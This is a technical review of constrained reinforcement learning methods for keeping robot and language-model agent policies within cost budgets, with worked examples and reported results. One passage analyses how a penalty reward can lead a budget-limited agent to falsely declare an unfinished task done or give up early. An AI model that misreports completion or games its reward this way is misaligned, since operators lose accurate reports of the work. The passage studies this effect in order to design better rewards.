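1. Compare the average reward and cost over the latest block of episodes with those over the block before. If either has changed by more than 10%, keep the current limit.
2. If both are stable and the cost is within the current limit, set a new limit slightly below the measured cost, but never below the deployment limit.
3. If both are stable but the cost is too high, add random noise to the policy so that it tries something else.

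This version also solved the second grid. They then tested all the schedules on a simulated car in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards, with the deployment limit in force for the last 5% of the training steps. Depending on the task, the dynamic schedule earned 40% to 900% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian trained on the strict limit, and 15% to 80% more than CPO. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is more informative because its policies met the limit with and without the curriculum, while the CPO policies broke it in both cases.

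The fixed schedules need a finite starting limit. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running the agent for a few episodes and using the cost it incurs. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) similarly trains its first stage with no limit, then sets the next stage's limit according to how well the resulting policy respected the constraints. On real hardware, where overspending does damage, the engineer can calculate the starting limit from the total cost allowed during training. The calculation can use the average limit of a linear schedule, which is halfway between its first and last values, and CPO's known bound on how far each update can overshoot the limit.

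Language models can have the same trouble with tight limits. *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching* (2026) trains a model to work from a small fraction of an image's tokens. It tightens the budget in stages because, with an extreme budget from the start, the model would have only very poor attempts to learn from. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) shrinks the target length for a model's reasoning by a constant factor at regular intervals, so the model can first find solutions with long reasoning and then learn to shorten it.

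### Extra budget that shrinks

Xu and colleagues start from CPO, which predicts how much each update will change the policy's cost, and add a correction to that prediction instead of setting a schedule in advance. The correction applies only to states that the agent reaches after it has exceeded the budget in that episode. If an update makes the policy less likely to repeat the actions it took in those states, the correction is negative and works as extra budget, which gives the policy more room to change in that safer direction. If the update makes those actions more likely, the correction tightens the limit.

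The correction is proportional to α/(1 − α), where α falls from nearly 1 towards 0 over training. This factor is 9 at α = 0.9, 1 at α = 0.5 and about 0.1 at α = 0.1, so most of the extra budget disappears early, and all of it is gone at α = 0.

On four simulated robot tasks, Xu and colleagues report returns at least as good as those of the best constrained method they compared theirs with. Their policies exceeded the cost limit early in training and ended within it or very close to it. When the researchers removed parts of their method, the full version had much higher returns than the reduced versions but also slightly higher costs. Some of its advantage may therefore come from allowing higher costs rather than from better exploration.

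### Alternating between reward and cost

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) presents ACPO, an algorithm that adjusts the cost limit itself. It alternates between maximising reward within the current limit and minimising cost without letting the reward fall below the level just reached. The cost at the end of the second step becomes the new limit for the first.

Suppose the three-route robot has a limit of 3 near-collisions and has learned a poor policy that uses all 3 to deliver 8 parcels. Minimising near-collisions leads it to the back streets, where it still delivers 8 parcels but has only 1 near-collision. With a limit of 1 it can't deliver more than 8, so the alternation stops there. This is too cautious if the operator's budget is 3, so ACPO moves the limit part of the way towards the budget, for example to 2, and starts again. If the budget is 0.5,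 ACPO lowers the limit part of the way and looks for the policy closest to the current one that meets the new limit.

Ma and colleagues compared ACPO with several fixed-limit methods on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25. These are the averages over five training runs for ACPO and CPO:

| Task | ACPO reward | ACPO cost | CPO reward | CPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.41 | 26.72 | 17.21 | 26.43 |
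| CarGoal1 | 26.50 | 26.90 | 19.79 | 27.69 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.01 | 24.30 | 13.81 | 35.06 |
| PointCircle1 | 27.08 | 1.12 | 32.69 | 12.88 |

On PointGoal1, ACPO earned 30% more reward than CPO at almost the same cost, but both were slightly over budget, so neither result shows what a compliant policy could earn. On CarGoal1, only PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget, with a reward of 20.68 and a cost of 21.02. On PointCircle1, however, ACPO left nearly all of its budget unused and earned less than CPO, which also complied on average, so ACPO itself was over-conservative.

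Their experiment with a simulated four-legged robot is better evidence, because every method met all of its limits. ACPO earned a normalised reward of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO (interior-point policy optimisation, whose penalty grows steeply as the cost approaches the limit) and 0.81 for PPO-Lagrangian. ACPO uses IPO to solve its two alternating problems, so the moving limits are the main difference between them. ACPO also used more of the budget. The limit on the cost of abrupt changes in the robot's actions was 2, and ACPO reached 1.44, IPO 0.94 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.29. The fixed-limit policies thus earned less reward and left more of the budget unused, as over-cautious policies would.

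Ma and colleagues also trained IPO with limits that tightened on a preset schedule, and it earned 0.86, hardly more than ordinary IPO. This gain is much smaller than those Shperberg and colleagues report. The most likely explanation is that a curriculum helps most when training under strict limits gets stuck early, and ordinary IPO was already doing quite well here.

### A penalty that starts before the limit

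Hazra and colleagues keep the limit fixed and change the shape of the penalty. Let x be the predicted cost minus the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, adds η times the following function to the loss that training minimises:

x if x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

Above the limit, each extra unit of cost adds η to the loss. Below it, the penalty per unit is η·exp(x/α), which shrinks as the cost falls further below the limit. With α = 0.5, it is 37% of the full penalty at half a unit below the limit and 2% at two units below. The policy therefore has some incentive to restrain its cost near the limit, but almost none to reduce a cost that is already low. If the penalty per unit stayed constant below the limit, the policy would keep giving up reward to reduce its cost. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) instead applies no penalty below the limit, to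 avoid unnecessary caution.

On simulated running robots with a limit of 25, Hazra and colleagues found that α = 0.5 gave good compliance and reasonable reward. Lowering α to 0.1 increased reward but caused frequent violations. In another set of tasks, with α = 1, IP3O had the best compliance of the methods they tested, but slightly lower reward.

Hazra and colleagues also state a theorem that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one whenever η is at least as large as the best multiplier. This doesn't always hold. The first robot, which chooses between the market and the ring road with a budget of 2, is a counterexample. Its best multiplier is 4/3. With η = 2 and α = 0.5, each extra near-collision just below the limit gains 4/3 of a parcel but adds nearly 2 to the penalty. The robot does best to stop at about 1.8 near-collisions, where the penalty for one more has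 fallen to a rate of 4/3, and it delivers about 7.1 parcels instead of 7⅓. The unused budget is generally about α times the logarithm of the ratio of η to the best multiplier. IP3O is therefore deliberately a little too cautious in order to be stable, and a second theorem in the same paper does allow for an error that grows with α and η.

### How many budgets to train for

Each run in the coding study took about 11 hours on two A100 graphics processors, so the ten runs took about 110 hours. The resulting policies may exceed the budget if it is later lowered, and they still comply but are too cautious if it is raised.

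When there is only one budget, training for others is wasted effort. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) does not tell a language model its budget, because training on many budgets would require separate attempts for every combination of prompt and budget. Instead, the paper's method tightens the budget during training until the model meets the strict deployment limit.

If the budget could fall anywhere in a range and the operator switches between several fixed-budget policies, the engineer has to decide how far apart to space the trained budgets. By the inequality in the previous section, rounding down from b to the nearest trained budget bᵢ loses at most λ(bᵢ)(b − bᵢ) in reward. To keep this loss within a tolerance, the gap above bᵢ should be no more than the tolerance divided by λ(bᵢ). The trained budgets should therefore be closer together where reward rises more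 steeply with budget.

With a tolerance of 1 parcel, the three-route robot needs policies spaced 0.25 apart for budgets between 0.5 and 1, where each near-collision is worth 4 parcels. Between 1 and 3, where each is worth 1 parcel, the policies can be 1 apart. Five policies are therefore enough, for budgets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 2 and 3, whereas even spacing at 0.25 would take eleven. No policy is needed above 3 because the budget no longer binds.

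If the limit applies to the average over shifts, the operator can do better than rounding down. With a budget of 2, the robot can use the policy for 1 on half its shifts and the policy for 3 on the other half, which gives an average of 9 parcels, the best possible. Mixed this way, policies for 0.5, 1 and 3 cover the whole range without loss. Mixing doesn't work if every shift has to stay within the budget.

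Noise between runs limits how closely the budgets can usefully be spaced. In the coding study, the average score rose by about 5 percentage points from a budget of 0.5 to 0.75 and by less than 2 from 0.75 to 1.0. An extra policy halfway between 0.75 and 1.0 would probably gain about 1 point, but the two runs at 1.0 differ by 1.4 points and the two at 0.5 by 3.6. Repeating a run and keeping the better policy is likely to be a better use of the same 11 hours. Rajput and Vogelstein caution that they tested only seven budgets, so the curve may have steep stretches between them.

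The average number of questions a policy asks can also differ from its nominal budget. One run at 0.75 asked 0.782 questions per problem and one at 1.0 asked 0.859, so these two policies differ much less than their nominal budgets do. An engineer should therefore assign each policy to a budget according to the measured number of questions it asks per problem, with a margin for sampling error.

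## Training one policy across many budgets in robotics and control

One policy can replace a set of fixed-budget policies if it receives the budget as an input and learns to act on it. In theory it performs as well as they do, but training has to produce good behaviour for budgets that may be rare or missing in the data, and every known way of doing this can make the policy more cautious than its budget requires. The early designs date from 2022 and 2023, and most later work builds on them.

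### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The simplest design gives the policy its remaining budget at every step, together with the ordinary state. The total budget alone is not enough if every shift must comply, because a robot with a limit of 3 near-collisions should drive differently at midday after three of them than after none. If δ is the remaining budget and c is the cost of the current step, the new remaining budget is

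δ′ = (δ − c)/γ.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the new budget is the old budget minus the cost of the step. With discounting, later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. For example, if γ is 0.9, the budget is 3 and the first step costs 1, the remaining 2 units cover 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 units of cost, counted from the next step onwards.

Sootla and colleagues used this idea in 2022 in Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"). Their algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget has run out. The policy therefore learns to keep every episode within its budget, and an operator can start it from different budgets. Simmer, a follow-up by the same group, changes the starting budget on a schedule to reduce violations during training. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that Sauté RL needs live interaction because it has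 to track the budget while the policy runs.

The penalty is one possible source of unnecessary caution. If the operator's limit applies to the average over shifts, penalizing each shift that overspends is stricter than the limit requires. At a budget of 2, this penalty would make the first delivery robot deliver 1⅓ fewer parcels a shift, however good the training. Lin and colleagues object to the whole approach on practical grounds, because a larger state and a larger dataset increase the resources needed for training.

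### Estimating values for budgets that training skipped

Live training can only try a limited number of budgets. Yao and colleagues designed CCPO (constraint-conditioned policy optimisation) in 2023 to fill in the rest. Several policies with different budgets first collect experience. From this experience, the algorithm estimates the future reward and the future cost of taking action a in state s under budget b, each in the form

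Q(s, a | b) = ψ(s, a) · z(b).

The vector ψ depends only on the situation and the action, and z depends only on the budget. So the algorithm needs only z(30) to estimate values at a budget of 30, and it can infer z(30) from budgets on either side. Yao and colleagues assume that each component of z is close to a polynomial in b. They prove that the estimation error shrinks as the number of training budgets grows.

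That assumption can fail where a larger budget makes a new option available. In the three-route town, the best average rewards at budgets of 0, 1 and 3 are 4, 8 and 10 parcels. The quadratic through these points, 4 + 5b − b², gives 10 parcels at a budget of 2, but the true value is 9. If the cost estimates had a similar error, the policy would overspend where they were too low and be too cautious where they were too high. The paper's safety guarantee limits only the overspending.

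CCPO then uses the estimates to work out better action probabilities for each budget, including budgets that no data-collecting policy used. It makes them proportional to

π_old(a | s, b) · exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η),

where Q_r and Q_c are the reward and cost estimates, λ is the price of cost at that budget, and η controls how far the probabilities may move from the old ones. Finally, it trains one network to reproduce these probabilities for all the budgets.

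Yao and colleagues collected data at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. In their simulations, a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" robot must either run fast between two boundaries or drive in a circle without leaving a zone narrower than the circle. They compared CCPO with two kinds of rival:

- A policy that receives the budget as part of its state, trained with SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a multiplier.
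- Fixed-budget policies for 20, 40 and 60, whose outputs they blend to cover other budgets. For 30, the blend is half the policy for 20 and half the policy for 40. For 10, it is 1.5 times the policy for 20 minus 0.5 times the policy for 40.

They trained the fixed-budget policies with multiplier versions of PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm. Each cell below gives the reward and then the average overspend, over all the test budgets:

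| Task | CCPO | Blended TRPO policies | Blended PPO policies | Budget added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711; 0.59 | 699; 4.50 | 638; 3.11 | 774; 5.32 |
| Car-Circle | 406; 1.60 | 461; 7.84 | 440; 9.09 | 332; 12.18 |
| Drone-Circle | 631; 0.32 | 381; 6.55 | 393; 0.45 | 694; 13.24 |
| Drone-Run | 459; 0.23 | 462; 47.97 | 399; 9.46 | 356; 8.66 |
| Ant-Run | 661; 3.13 | 630; 0.22 | 636; 5.16 | 616; 8.47 |

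CCPO exceeded its budgets by the least on every task except Ant-Run. Yao and colleagues rank methods by safety first and compare rewards only among those that stay within budget, so by that rule the blended TRPO policies did better on Ant-Run. Doubling the number of fixed-budget policies improved the blends only a little. Over the first four tasks, blends of TRPO policies trained for six budgets from 20 to 70 had an average reward of 506 and an average excess over budget of 12.5, compared with 552 and 0.7 for CCPO.

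These results are good evidence that one policy can roughly follow budgets it never trained on, but weak evidence about whether it is too cautious, because the overspend is 0 whether a policy uses all of its budget or none of it. On Ball-Circle and Drone-Circle, policies with the budget added to their state earned about 10% more reward than CCPO. But those policies also overspent, so it is unclear how much of the extra reward a policy that stayed within budget could have earned.

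The blends are a poor substitute for a fixed-budget policy trained at each test budget, which could have revealed any caution in the multi-budget policy. If one drone policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, an equal blend of the two flies straight into it. On Drone-Circle, the blended TRPO policies earned 292 at the new budgets and 381 over all budgets, so they did better at the budgets they were trained for. At a budget of 30, alternating between the policies for 20 and 40 from one episode to the next would have been a stronger baseline.

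Yao and colleagues attribute overspending by the policies that receive the budget in the state to training on only three budgets, which leaves the network unable to distinguish well between them. The same problem could plausibly cause caution, if a policy with a budget of 40 behaved as if it had 20, but the rival policies in this experiment mostly overspent.

### Planning from recorded runs

Offline training relies on records of what earlier operators did, and perhaps few of them ever used a generous budget well. Lin and colleagues designed their 2023 planner, TREBI (trajectory-based real-time budget inference), for this kind of data. It learns what whole recorded runs look like using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. At deployment, the planner generates possible runs from the current state, steers them towards high reward and low enough cost, and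 carries out the first action.

For a budget b, the ideal plan excludes every run τ whose cost exceeds b. It selects each of the others with probability proportional to

p(τ) · exp(αR(τ)),

where p(τ) is the run's frequency in the records and R(τ) is its reward. The constant α depends on how far the planner may depart from the records. Lin and colleagues prove that this solution exists if the records contain enough compliant runs. The required share falls as the permitted departure grows. Excluding every run over budget is again stricter than limiting the average.

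Suppose half of the three-route robot's recorded shifts used the canal path, 40% the back streets and 10% the high street, and α is 0.5. At a budget of 1, the planner excludes the high street and takes the back streets on about 86% of shifts, averaging 7.4 parcels out of a possible 8. At a budget of 3, all three routes are allowed, but the planner takes the high street on only 37% of shifts because few recorded shifts used it. It averages 8.4 parcels out of a possible 10, and 1.6 near-collisions against a budget of 3.

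The shortfall is therefore larger at the generous budget, where good examples are scarcer. A larger α would reduce it but make the planner rely more on a few records. In this example, those records are enough to show that the high street is worth 10 parcels. In a noisy environment, a few good runs may just have been lucky, so staying close to common behaviour is a reasonable precaution.

### Labelling records with the budget they used

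In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat the total cost of each recorded run as the budget for that run. Their algorithm, CCAC, labels the first step with this total and subtracts each cost as it occurs. A run with three near-collisions becomes an example of how to behave with a budget of 3. The runs therefore provide examples for many budgets, but none for a budget above the highest total cost of any run.

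CCAC uses a generator to create additional states and actions similar to the recorded ones, and a classifier to estimate whether each would exceed a given budget. When training the *critic*, the network that estimates future cost, the algorithm raises the estimates for actions classified as over budget. The policy then maximises reward among actions whose estimated cost fits the budget. Raising the estimates is meant to keep the policy away from actions that are dangerous or poorly supported by the data.

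Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this pessimism also raises the estimates for some acceptable actions close to the boundary. They expect the policy to be "mildly conservative" as a result, but report no noticeable effect on performance. The overestimate in their formula depends on the ratio of how often the generator produces an action as an over-budget example to how often that action occurs in the records. A rare action near the boundary can therefore receive a large overestimate, even if its true cost is acceptable.

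The labels could also make the policy more cautious, because they record how much budget a run went on to use rather than how much it needed. Suppose the back streets and the high street both start at the same bridge. If most recorded robots that crossed the bridge continued to the high street, most examples of crossing are labelled 3. The classifier may then reject the bridge at a budget of 1, although a robot can cross it and take the back streets. This effect is plausible, but I know of no experiment that isolates it.

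### Removing actions that need too much budget

Brahmanage and Kumar avoid the problem at the bridge by considering the lowest total cost an action could lead to if the robot minimised its cost from then on. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability reinforcement learning (BCRL), was published in March 2026. It builds on reachability analysis, a branch of control theory used to work out the states from which a system can still stay safe. BCRL extends this analysis from avoiding forbidden states to keeping total cost within a budget.

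The algorithm has three parts:

1. It ignores reward and estimates, from the records, the least achievable expected future cost from each state, V*(s), and after each action, Q*(s, a).
2. It attaches a random budget δ to each recorded step, drawn evenly between Q*(s, a) and a maximum, and works out the budget for the next step.
3. It trains a policy to maximise reward on these extended records, with the budget as an input.

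An action is permitted at budget δ only if Q*(s, a) ≤ δ. For the three-route robot, the least costs are 0 for the canal path, 1 for the back streets and 3 for the high street. Training can therefore pair a record of the canal path with any budget, but a record of the high street only with budgets of 3 or more. At a budget of 1, the policy learns only from the canal path and the back streets, and chooses the more rewarding one.

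Because the limit is already in the data, reward training needs no multiplier and avoids the oscillation that multipliers cause. The algorithm also uses every recorded step, so training for generous budgets does not depend on a few high-cost runs. Strict budgets may lack examples instead. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the paper's formula gives a maximum budget of 100, so only about 2% of the budgets drawn for a harmless action fall below 2.

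The policy still imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that look better than average, so a good action that is rare in the records can remain too rare in the policy, as with TREBI.

The paper extends the method to several limits by giving each cost its own budget and permitting only actions that pass every test. This can leave the robot with no permitted action. If both limits are 0.5 in the earlier example with late parcels, the starting state passes both tests, because the robot can avoid all near-collisions by taking the canal path and all late parcels by taking the high street. But each of the three routes breaks at least one limit.

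### The soft budget update

When each action has only one possible outcome, BCRL can use the ordinary update, (δ − c)/γ. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if the policy is also deterministic, removing actions by this rule is equivalent to enforcing the budget. But when the limit applies to average cost, the best policy may be a random mixture, like the one that delivers 9 parcels in the three-route town at a budget of 2. BCRL removes the high street because its cost of 3 exceeds the budget, so the robot delivers 8.

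Random outcomes cause another problem. Suppose a parade blocks the streets on half of all shifts, and the robot finds out only after it sets off. On parade shifts, it cannot avoid 2 near-collisions. On clear shifts, it can either avoid them all or take a fast route that has 1. It delivers 10 parcels when it takes the fast route and 6 on any other shift. The operator allows an average of 1 near-collision per shift, and the robot averages exactly 1 if it never takes the fast route.

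With the ordinary update, the robot still has a budget of 1 after it sets off. On parade shifts, it exceeds this budget because it has 2 near-collisions anyway. On clear shifts, the budget permits the fast route. The average is then 1.5 near-collisions, which exceeds the limit.

BCRL's *soft* update instead sets the next budget to

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ,

where s′ is the state that actually follows. Each possible next state receives the least it needs, plus an equal share of whatever is left over. In the example nothing is left over, so the robot receives 2 on parade shifts and 0 on clear ones, and its average is exactly 1.

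The theorem behind the update assumes that V* and Q* are exact and that the initial budget is at least the least achievable expected cost. It then guarantees that the robot always has a permitted action, and that any policy restricted to permitted actions meets the budget on average. The proof rests on a short calculation. Q* equals the current cost plus γ times the average of V* over the next states, so

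c + γE[δ′] = c + γE[V*(s′)] + δ − Q*(s, a) = δ.

The current cost plus the discounted average next budget therefore always equals the current budget. Applying this equation at every step shows that the expected total cost cannot exceed the initial budget.

Every policy that BCRL permits meets the CMDP limit, but BCRL also excludes some policies that meet it. Suppose the operator raises the average limit to 1.5. The best policy takes the fast route on every clear shift, which gives an average of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 near-collisions and (6 + 10)/2 = 8 parcels per shift. BCRL adds the 0.5 left over to both kinds of shift, so the budgets become 2.5 on parade shifts and 0.5 on clear ones. The fast route causes 1 near-collision on a clear shift, so BCRL excludes it. The robot then averages 6 parcels and 1 near-collision per shift.

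This loss would remain even with perfect estimates and unlimited data, because the soft update cannot move budget from parade shifts, where it is useless, to clear shifts, where it would yield 4 more parcels. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their constraint may be stricter than the original one.

They measured the loss in a grid world. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise in one of the other three directions. The grid is small enough for a linear program to find the exact CMDP optimum, so the test separates the effect of the rule from learning errors. At both budgets they tried, BCRL met the limit whenever any policy could. Its reward was slightly below the optimum when movement was noisy and reached the optimum as the noise disappeared. They describe the gap as small and plot it without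 giving numbers.

The grid world therefore confirms that the rule can reduce reward somewhat, but it is too simple to show how large the loss might be elsewhere. The expected cost is above zero only because of the noise, so the noiseless case is an easy test. It does not cover problems like the three-route town, where the best policy is a mixture even though every outcome is certain.

### What the experiments show about caution

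The five possible sources of caution have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Source of caution | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimated future costs | Demonstrated on some tasks | Changing BCRL's cost estimates |
| A stricter substitute constraint | Demonstrated | The examples above and the grid world |
| Pessimism about actions missing from the data | Plausible | Guo and colleagues expect a mild effect but report no noticeable loss |
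| Too few examples at generous budgets | Plausible | Arithmetic for TREBI |
| A network that blurs neighbouring budgets | Plausible | CCPO's rivals mostly overspent |

The best evidence on overestimated costs comes from a setting in BCRL called the cost expectile. At 0.5, the estimate for a state is roughly the average future cost of the recorded actions there. Lower values bring it closer to the cheapest recorded action, which is what V* should measure. A setting that is too high makes the least achievable cost look larger than it is, so BCRL removes actions that the budget would allow. Brahmanage and Kumar report these results, with reward on a standard scale, followed by cost as a fraction of the limit:

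| Cost expectile | DroneRun | HopperVelocity | AntRun | BallRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58; 0.54 | 0.39; 1.19 | 0.68; 0.95 | 0.20; 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.16; 0.11 | 0.66; 0.80 | 0.62; 0.47 | 0.06; 3.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.01; 0.00 | 0.43; 0.21 | 0.62; 0.33 | 0.01; 3.79 |

On DroneRun, raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced both reward and cost to about zero. The policy at 0.2 learned from the same records and stayed within budget on average, so the policy at 0.4 was more cautious than it needed to be. The same pattern appears on HopperVelocity between 0.3 and 0.4. On BallRun, however, the policy at a higher setting went over budget much more and earned less reward, possibly because few recorded actions then qualify at the tested budgets, which leaves the policy little to imitate.

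Policies can just as easily exceed their budget. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the cost estimates after 20% of the usual steps, the policy for CarCircle1 incurred 2.79 times the permitted cost, compared with 0.50 times after full training. Its reward was also higher, at 0.68 instead of 0.50. They call the effect of stopping early minor, which fits most of the six tasks but neither of the two CarCircle tasks.

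Errors in the cost estimates are also the most likely reason that the soft update earned less reward than the ordinary update on nine simulated driving tasks. Only the soft update relies on those estimates. Brahmanage and Kumar describe the tasks as deterministic, so the two updates would give identical budgets if the cost estimates were exact. Policies trained with the ordinary update earned an average reward of 0.69 and used 81% of the budget, while those trained with the soft update earned 0.48 and used 52%. On one task, the ordinary update earned 0.94, while the soft update earned 0.65 and used only 14% of its budget.

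Using less of the budget did not always reduce reward. On another driving task, both versions earned 0.78, though one used 68% of the budget and the other 36%. On the 29 benchmark tasks with random dynamics, the soft update earned slightly more than the ordinary one while using less budget. Other differences between the two versions outweighed any theoretical loss from the soft update on those tasks.

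There is one more substitute constraint to consider, because the tested policies did not use the soft update when they ran. The benchmark limits a plain total over a fixed number of steps, whereas BCRL learns discounted costs. At each step, the program therefore divides the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps and calculates the discounted cost of spending it at that rate:

δ = (b − cost so far)/(H − t) × (1 − γ^(H−t))/(1 − γ),

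where H is the length of the episode and t is the current step. The theorem for the soft update doesn't cover this rule.

Suppose the limit is 20, the episode has 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99. The formula gives a budget of about 2.0 at the start. A useful shortcut with a cost of 1 on each of the first ten steps has a discounted cost of about 9.6, so the policy's training data would exclude it at that budget, even though its total cost of 10 is only half the limit. With 100 steps left and no cost so far, the formula gives about 12.7, which would allow the same shortcut. A policy could therefore be too cautious early in an episode but not later, if the best use of its budget comes at the beginning.

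Brahmanage and Kumar argue that their set of permitted actions is not too restrictive, because almost all recorded actions in most environments qualify once the remaining discounted budget is at least 15. But in an episode of 1,000 steps, even a limit of 80 converts to a discounted budget of only about 8 at the start. At a discounted budget of 5, 99% of recorded actions qualified in some environments but only 65% in AntCircle. Where almost all actions qualify, the policy could still be too cautious, because the few excluded actions may be the ones that earn the most reward.

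## Training language-model agents across many budgets

The software that runs a language-model agent can count tokens, calls and turns exactly, so errors in measuring cost, which made some robot policies too cautious, matter much less here. The agent's caution depends largely on how training scores runs that end close to the limit.

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (4B and 9B). In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code that operates simulated apps to carry out everyday digital requests. The budget limits its turns (called steps), its calls to the apps' programming interfaces (API calls), or the tokens it generates, including its reasoning. In BabyAI, the agent reads text descriptions of a grid world and replies with moves. The budget limits its turns, each of which can contain several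 moves.

Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of environment and resource, so an agent with a token budget did not also have to limit its API calls. Each policy trained on six budgets, drawn with equal probability. For the 9B model in AppWorld, these were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. They chose these budgets by first training a model on task success alone and recording how many steps it used. The smallest budget is the 1st percentile of that model's use and the largest is the 90th, so a model that behaved the same way would finish within 10 steps in only about one run in a hundred.

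Telling a model its budget is not enough to make it use that budget well. The agent's prompt gives the total and remaining budget, along with advice such as putting several API calls into one block of code when steps are limited, because a block counts as one step however many calls it contains. The untrained models received the same information, but even with 36 steps, the 9B model completed only 37% of tasks within budget and the 4B model 19%. The model trained on success alone was also given its budget, but the number of steps it used changed relatively little from one budget to another.

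### How the rewards treat overspending

Let R be 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, and let c be the cost of the run divided by its budget, so that a run is over budget when c > 1. Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. Five of them show the main choices:

- **Trunc** stops the run before it exceeds the budget and scores R at that point.
- **Gate** lets the run continue, but gives R only if c ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise.
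- **Gate-Neg** gives R if c ≤ 1 and −1 otherwise.
- **Sigmoid-Gate** gives R + 1 − 2σ(2·max(0, c − 1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The penalty is 0 up to the budget and approaches 1 as the overspend grows.
- **Dual** gives R − ½·min(1, max(0, c − 1)), and subtracts a further Λ if c > 1.

Λ is the penalty for overspending described earlier, which training adjusts separately for each budget. It rises when more than 5% of recent runs at that budget overspend and falls when fewer do, but it always stays between 0 and 0.5. With a budget of 10 steps, the rewards are:

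| Reward | Success in 9 steps | Failure in 9 | Success in 11 | Failure in 11 | Success in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 | 0 | 0 (stopped at 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| Dual, Λ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dual, Λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0 |

Gate-Neg scores a within-budget failure in 9 steps one point higher than an over-budget success in 11. Trunc and Gate score them equally, while Sigmoid-Gate and Dual score the success higher. Lamb and colleagues cap Λ at 0.5 so that Dual's two penalties never add up to more than 1. Under Dual, a success over budget therefore never scores less than a failure within it.

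This ordering affects what an agent should do near the limit. Suppose an AppWorld agent is almost out of steps. It can declare the task finished although it isn't, which ends the run as a failure within budget, or it can continue, with probability p of succeeding in time and 1 − p of running over. Under Gate-Neg, continuing has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and giving up has a reward of 0, so the agent should continue only if p is above one half. Under Gate, continuing has an expected reward of p, so any chance of success justifies it. With a 40% chance of success, an agent that maximises expected reward would give up under Gate-Neg but continue under Gate.

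Whether giving up is too cautious depends on how the operator enforces the budget. If software stops every run at the budget, an agent that carries on can't overspend, so giving up only loses a 40% chance of success. If nothing stops the run and the operator tolerates overspending in only 5% of runs, an agent that often takes a 60% risk of overspending will exceed that rate.

Gate-Neg can also teach an agent to give up before it has learned to do the task. The training algorithm takes eight runs with the same task and budget, subtracts their average score from each, and makes the actions in above-average runs more likely. Suppose that, with a budget of 10, two runs succeed in 11 steps, four fail in 14 and two fail in 9. Under Gate, all eight score 0, so the group provides no training signal and the algorithm discards it. Under Gate-Neg, the average is −0.75. The two short failures are 0.75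 above it, while the successes and the long failures are all 0.25 below it, so training encourages the agent to fail sooner. Under Sigmoid-Gate, the successes are 0.87 above average and the short failures are 0.04 below, so training reinforces the successful runs. Groups like this are probably most common early in training, at the tightest budgets.

### Success within budget and compliance

Lamb and colleagues measure two outcomes. *Success within budget*, which they call budget utility, is the share of runs that complete the task without overspending. *Natural compliance* is the share of runs that end within budget when no software cuts them off, whether or not they succeed. An evaluator needs both measures, because an agent could achieve perfect compliance by ending every run immediately, without completing any tasks.

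They summarise success using *regret*, which is the gap at each budget between a method's success within budget and the highest success among the ten methods. They average regret over budgets and then over eight settings: three AppWorld resources and BabyAI, each with two model sizes.

| Reward | Mean regret, in percentage points | Highest success at a budget | Within 2 points of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
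| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% of the time | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |

Gate-Neg generally had the best natural compliance. It was also among the most compliant methods on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, without further training. But no method complied perfectly at every budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

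Gate and Gate-Neg differ only in whether an overspent run scores 0 or −1, so their difference in regret is the study's best evidence that a reward can make an agent too cautious. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the policy "more hesitant near the budget boundary", but they don't isolate the cause. A direct test would count the tasks on which the Gate agent succeeded and the Gate-Neg agent stopped early with budget left. Gate-Neg had the highest success at a given budget more often than Gate or Dual did, so its losses must be concentrated in certain budgets or settings.

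Small differences in regret mean little, because most of the comparisons use one training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one setting with two more random seeds, success varied by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate and by about ten points at intermediate budgets for Linear-Mag, another of their rewards, whose penalty grows in proportion to the overspend. Averaging over eight settings removes some of this noise, but the 0.41-point difference between Dual and Gate is still too small to rank them.

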